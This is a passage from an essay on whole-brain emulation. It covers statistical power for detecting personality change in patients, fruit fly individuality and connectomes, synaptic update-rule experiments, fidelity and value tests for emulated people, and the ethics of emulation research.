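The last calculation matters most for a claim of robustness. A study of 20 patients that finds "no significant change" does not rule out a shift of 0.2 SD in either direction.

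Those figures are for patients without a comparison group. With a comparison group, the study has to estimate the difference between two averages, so detecting a shift of 0.2 SD takes about 157 people per group, or 141 if the analysis adjusts for each person's starting score.

Comparing averages would still miss a treatment that makes some patients kinder and others more callous. If the treatment typically shifted people by 0.3 SD in either direction without changing the mean, the SD of the recorded changes would rise only from 0.63 to 0.70. Detecting that increase would take about 760 people per group.

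Detecting rare, drastic changes takes even larger samples. Suppose one patient in 200 falls by 3 SD on agreeableness and the rest don't change. If researchers count everyone whose score falls by more than 2 SD, measurement error alone will produce about 0.8 cases per 1,000 people, while the treated group will have about 5.5 per 1,000. Telling these rates apart with 80% power takes about 2,200 people in each group. If hospitals average 50 suitable operations a year, 20 hospitals would need a little over two years to recruit the treated group.

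Large household surveys already have personality scores from before people fell ill, but they contain few patients with any one condition. *Big Five personality predict epilepsy diagnosis in 7 years* (Kang, 2023) used a British panel of 17,789 people who had completed a Big Five questionnaire. Seven years later, only 175 of them had epilepsy, and presumably very few of those had undergone surgery. Clinical studies recruit patients with a particular condition but lack scores from before the illness, and they can also be small. *Personality Functioning in Current Epilepsy Patients and People Recovered from Epilepsy* cites a two-year study of 60 people with chronic epilepsy, which is almost enough to detect an average shift of 0.2 SD but far too few to study rare changes.

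Adding questions to projects that already follow patients would be cheaper than starting new ones. The Parkinson's Progression Markers Initiative recruits people soon after diagnosis, many before they have taken any medication, and already includes questions about compulsive behaviour. GENFI in Europe and Canada and ALLFTD in North America follow families with inherited frontotemporal dementia. UK Biobank has neuroticism scores and medical records for most of its half a million volunteers. A values survey and a yearly informant report would add perhaps half an hour to a visit.

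### Individuality in fruit flies

Researchers could conceivably compare a fruit fly's behavior with a complete map of its synapses, which no hospital study can do with a patient's personality. Individual flies have stable habits, and researchers can test thousands of them before examining their brains.

In an experiment published in 2020, flies walked back and forth between two black stripes. Some took a narrow path and others meandered. A fly's score on this measure on one day correlated at 0.74 to 0.77 with its score on another. The differences didn't seem to be genetic, because the offspring of narrow walkers walked like the offspring of meanderers, and highly inbred flies varied as much as ordinary ones.

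The researchers traced the habit to a group of neurons that connects the two sides of the visual system. Chance events during development make the wiring of these neurons more lopsided in some flies than in others. Among 103 flies, those with more lopsided wiring took straighter paths, and this one feature accounted for about 45% of the variation (a correlation of 0.67). The link disappeared when the researchers silenced the neurons, and making the wiring more lopsided improved the flies' aim.

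Other habits are harder to predict from the brain. Churgin, Lavrentovich and colleagues (2025), in *A neural correlate of individual odor preference in Drosophila*, let flies choose between two unpleasant smells and then recorded activity in their smell circuits. Activity in the second layer of neurons accounted for about 20% of the variation in preference among 69 flies, while activity in the first layer predicted almost nothing. The measurements were noisy, and the researchers estimated that perfect ones would raise the 20% to 46%, with an uncertainty range of 6% to 90%. The density of a protein at the synapses between the two layers also predicted preference, but accounted for only 9% of the variation.

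In *Phototactic personality in fruit flies and its suppression by serotonin and white*, Kain, Stokes and de Bivort (2012) found that genetically identical flies differ in whether they run towards light when startled, and that serotonin reduces these differences. Later results are less clear-cut. *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster* (2021) reports that a drug that raises serotonin made Finnish flies more alike, while a drug that blocks serotonin production made Kenyan flies more varied. In *Contrasting Effects of Larval Escitalopram and Serotonin-Synthesis Inhibitor on Adult Phototaxis* (2025), larvae given the antidepressant escitalopram grew into adults that avoided light more on average. The researchers interpret this as a shift in the flies' typical choice rather than an increase in randomness.

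The largest dataset suggests the effect depends on the behaviour. De Bivort, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Precise Quantification of Behavioral Individuality From 80 Million Decisions Across 183,000 Flies*, recorded flies turning left or right in Y-shaped mazes. Most serotonin treatments changed the spread between flies by 10% or less, but one drug increased the spread in the number of turns by 16% in one version of the experiment and 25% in another. The flies' turning preferences also had more extreme cases than a bell curve would have. If the same is true of changes in patients' scores, the estimate of 2,200 people per group is too low.

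De Bivort and colleagues raised their treated flies on drugged food from the egg, so they could compare groups of flies but not the same fly on and off the drug. A study that joined behaviour, drugs and wiring in the same animal could work like this:

1. Test 1,000 adult flies twice on several habits.
2. Give half of them a serotonin drug, test all of them again, then withdraw the drug and repeat the tests.
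3. Preserve the brains and map the circuits behind those habits in a selection of flies.

If wiring predicted both a fly's ordinary habits and its response to the drug, a connectome might contain most of what a modeller needs. If it predicted only the ordinary habits, flies would resemble the crabs whose ganglia behaved alike until heat exposed their differences, and the modeller would also need to measure receptors and ion channels. The drug would have to be strong enough to expose such differences. De Bivort and colleagues expected from the crab research that heat would make flies differ more, but at 32 to 33°C the flies differed less on two of three measures. The researchers suspect that this wasn't hot enough.

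About 15 mapped brains would be enough to detect a link as strong as the one between lopsided wiring and walking, and about 37 for one as strong as Churgin's. But these numbers apply only if researchers choose the circuit in advance. *Whole-brain annotation and multi-connectome cell typing of Drosophila* (2024) describes a map with 15.1 million connections between neurons. Testing all of them at the usual 5% threshold would produce roughly 750,000 links by chance.

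Mapping 15 whole fly brains would cost about $200 million at $100 per neuron. *Driver lines for studying associative learning in Drosophila* (2025) predicts that researchers will be able to examine only relatively few brains this way for the foreseeable future. Light microscopes show less detail, but the same project used them to image over 6,000 fly brains. One brain had two copies of a serotonin neuron on one side, where there is normally only one. Such a fly would be a very good subject for testing a serotonin drug if researchers could identify it while it was alive.

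### Forecasts and sensitivity maps

A personality change is easy to explain after it has happened, because almost any lesion touches some circuit that could account for it. Predicting the change beforehand is a better test of a model. In the patient study, several teams could receive each person's brain scan, surgical plan and starting scores, and submit their forecasts to an independent registrar before the operation. The forecasts would have to be more accurate than two simple baselines, one predicting no change and the other predicting the average change for that operation.

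Without repeated tests, measurement error could make a good model look useless. If patients' true changes have an SD of 0.3, even a perfect forecast would correlate at only 0.43 with the recorded changes, because most of the variation in the recorded changes is error. Testing each patient four times before and four times after the operation would raise this ceiling to about 0.69, assuming the errors are independent and nothing else about the patient changes.

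Modellers could also search for the changes that matter most by changing each parameter slightly, recording how the behaviour responds, and working out which combinations cancel out and which reinforce each other. They would then test the most and least dangerous combinations in live animals.

Testing every pair of parameters quickly becomes impractical as models grow. A pyloric model with 31 parameters has 465 pairs, but a fly model with one adjustable parameter for each of its 127,400 neurons has about 8 billion. Zanichelli and colleagues note that newer simulation software supports automatic differentiation, which can calculate the effect of a tiny change in every parameter at once. The technique is unreliable for large changes, though, and a circuit that tolerates every tiny change may still crash beyond some threshold.

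Models also need better data to fit. Many different model settings reproduce the same recordings, so Zanichelli and colleagues recommend stimulating or silencing chosen neurons and recording how the others respond. They also want activity and wiring from the same individual, which very few datasets have. Researchers are building one such dataset for a larval zebrafish. They recorded over 70,000 of its neurons for about two hours, published a benchmark called ZAPBench for predicting the neurons' activity, and are now mapping the wiring of the same fish's brain.

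### Measuring update rules

None of this reveals how synapses change over weeks. Current methods that can see every synapse destroy the tissue, so researchers can't map a brain, let it learn and map it again. A more direct approach is to grow neurons in a dish:

1. Grow a known type of human neuron from stem cells, which takes one to three months.
2. Stimulate it in a set pattern, with set amounts of dopamine, serotonin or a drug.
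3. Wait for a set time, from minutes to weeks.
4. Preserve the neuron and measure its synapses and the molecules in them.

Each neuron gives only one measurement, because the last step kills it. A rough estimate from 2026 puts the cost of a million measurements at about $100 million and of a hundred million at $5–10 billion. Nobody knows how many are needed. If there are 1,000 relevant types of neuron, testing each with every combination of ten patterns of stimulation, ten chemical conditions and ten waiting times would take a million measurements, with no repeats. Adding two more chemicals at ten doses each would raise that to a hundred million. A million measurements would be enough only if the rules are simple enough for researchers to skip most combinations.

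Computer simulations of the molecules inside a synapse could replace some of the experiments. Each simulation would currently cost about $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a measurement in a dish. Researchers might need 10 to 100 times fewer simulations than measurements, because a simulation records the whole process and not just its end point, but simulations would still cost more overall. Better algorithms might lower the cost enough to make up the difference.

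A pilot study could answer a narrower question for far less money. Researchers could measure how synapses between neurons in a dish change with and without pramipexole, then put both versions of the rule for those changes into a model that learns from rewards. If the two models behaved the same way after 10,000 simulated choices, learning would look robust to that drug. If one had come to prefer risky bets, the researchers would know which difference in the rule to study next. They would still have to check the rule in live animals, since neurons in a dish lack a body, sleep and their usual neighbours.

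### Tests for an emulation

In *Building Brains on a Computer*, Schons argues that an emulation must include at least the wiring, the activity of the neurons, some non-neuronal cells and modulators such as hormones, and the changes that come with learning. No existing model has all of these. If one did, its makers would still need a way to tell whether it was a good copy of a particular person, but Zanichelli and colleagues say the field has no standard criteria for judging emulations.

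*Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) proposes testing at two levels, one of which is network dynamics. Tests at this level compare how often neurons fire, how their spikes are spaced and how closely groups of neurons synchronise. They can catch faults in the simulation itself. For example, if the program updates the neurons too rarely, the simulated neurons may fire in unison when real ones wouldn't.

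Cognitive and behavioural tests compare the emulated person with the original on memory, planning, language, social understanding, professional skills and personal memories. The emulation should match the original's scores, not improve on them, so a copy of someone with dyslexia should have trouble reading. Linssen and Koene want each test to give consistent results and measure what it is supposed to. They regard even a comprehensive set of tests as necessary but not sufficient.

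They also expect uploading itself to change someone's personality, desires and goals, since the person has lost their body. They therefore suggest testing the emulation immediately, before it has had time to react. But errors in the update rules are hardest to see at that stage. The makers could deal with both problems by running two versions of the emulation, one more detailed than the other, through the same experiences for several months. Both would have been through the shock of uploading, so if they diverged, the difference in detail would be the likely cause.

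A reasonable standard is that a copy is close enough if it differs from the original no more than the original differs from himself over time. Suppose a man makes the same set of choices twice, a month apart, and changes his mind on 10% of them. With a margin of two percentage points, his copy passes if it disagrees with him on no more than 12%. The set would need about 2,800 choices for a perfect copy to have an 80% chance of showing that it meets this standard. At ten seconds per choice, the man would need nearly 16 hours to answer them all twice.

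The direction of the disagreements matters as well as their number. If he changed his mind on 280 choices, mostly through indecision, about half the changes should be towards the more selfish option. Chance alone would almost never produce more than about 165 changes in that direction. A copy that also disagreed with him on 280 choices, but chose the more selfish option in 200 of them, would meet the 12% limit and still have worse values.

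The standard needs some safeguards. A man who remembers his first answers will look more consistent than he is, so the second set should use reworded questions. If his answers vary widely, a poor copy could pass, so the standard should also limit how much disagreement it allows. Known scanning methods would destroy his brain, so he couldn't be retested alongside his copy a year later. He would have to take the tests for several years before the scan, to show how much he normally changes in a year.

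Researchers could practice this on flies first. A fly's path on one day predicts its path on another with a correlation of about 0.75, so a model built from that fly's brain should predict its path about as well. A model of the average fly, however lifelike, would not predict how one fly's path differs from another's.

Mice would be a much harder test, because learning plays a larger part in their behaviour. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust estimated that a mouse connectome could take up to 17 years and that proofreading alone would cost $7–21 billion. Schons thinks that newer ways of enlarging tissue, colour-coding neurons and tracing them with AI could cut this to about five years and $100 million. That estimate covers the wiring diagram of one mouse, and a test of individuality needs several.

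### Values in unfamiliar situations

The choices that matter most for safety are ones the original person has never faced, such as whether to give up power that nobody could take back. So there is no record of what he did, and his own prediction of what he would do may be wrong. The patient EVR, for example, gave good answers to hypothetical problems but made bad decisions in his own life.

Researchers could test the copy in gradually stranger situations and see how fast its agreement with the original falls. More tests in ordinary situations would mostly expose errors about ordinary life. Before the scan, the original would work through invented situations in virtual reality, some close to his own life and others set in societies with unfamiliar rules. Researchers would set aside his responses to half of them for testing and never use those responses to adjust the copy. Suppose the copy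 agrees with him 90% of the time in familiar settings, 89% in slightly odd ones and 75% in very odd ones, while he matches his own earlier responses 90% of the time in all of them. The copy has probably learned his habits but not whatever produces them. If its agreement stayed close to 90%, we would have some reason to trust it in slightly stranger situations, but not in ones far stranger than any it had faced.

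A copy made more intelligent is also harder to assess, because it should sometimes disagree with the original. A doctor who learns that a treatment doesn't work will stop prescribing it without any change in her values. Researchers could try to separate better understanding from different values by explaining the enhanced copy's reasons to an unenhanced copy and giving it plenty of time to think. If the unenhanced copy came to agree, the enhancement had probably improved the reasoning. However, a much more intelligent mind might also persuade it of something false, so researchers would need other enhanced copies to argue the opposite case. Nobody has a good test for reasoning that no unenhanced person can follow.

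### Ethical limits

The patient studies raise fairly ordinary problems. Researchers must not delay urgent surgery to create a comparison group, and they need a plan for what to do when a wife reports that her husband has become cruel and he disagrees. Patients should decide before treatment whether their doctors may act on such a report, because afterwards they may lack the insight to judge it.

Emulations raise harder ethical problems, because the first attempts would probably go wrong. Linssen and Koene warn that low-fidelity emulations could be prone to mental illness or suffer from disorders that don't exist in nature. In Bradley and Saad's thought experiment, Emma's brain runs for the equivalent of several million years with little coherence, then for about another million in states resembling dreams or psychosis, before she can think clearly. Her makers delete many versions of her during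 this time, when she is no threat to anyone.

Bradley and Saad think a system deserves moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it has interests of its own. By that standard, many of the most informative experiments on an emulation would be wrong or close to it. Simulating a vmPFC lesion in a copy of a healthy person would show exactly what the lesion does to that person, but it would also mean deliberately giving someone brain damage. Bradley and Saad mention a 2024 supercomputer study of Parkinson's disease, which remarks that virtual interventions don't have the limits that experiments on patients do. This is reasonable for a network of simplified neurons, but not for an emulated person who could be frightened by what was happening to them.

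Some precautions would reduce the harm. Researchers could do as much as possible with isolated circuits and simple animals, and emulate a whole person only after the same methods had worked in several mammals. They could agree in advance on signs of distress that would end a run, and have someone outside the project watch for them. They could store a failed emulation instead of deleting it, in case someone later learns how to repair it. The person to be scanned could specify which tests they accept, though a copy that wakes up confused should be able to withdraw consent.

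These precautions conflict with the need for evidence. Short runs limit suffering, but errors in update rules appear only in long ones. Finding rare disasters takes large samples, but running 1,000 copies for a week each adds up to 19 years of someone's life, and if one copy in 200 becomes psychotic, about five will during the test. A drug company that expected those results in human volunteers would not get permission for the trial.
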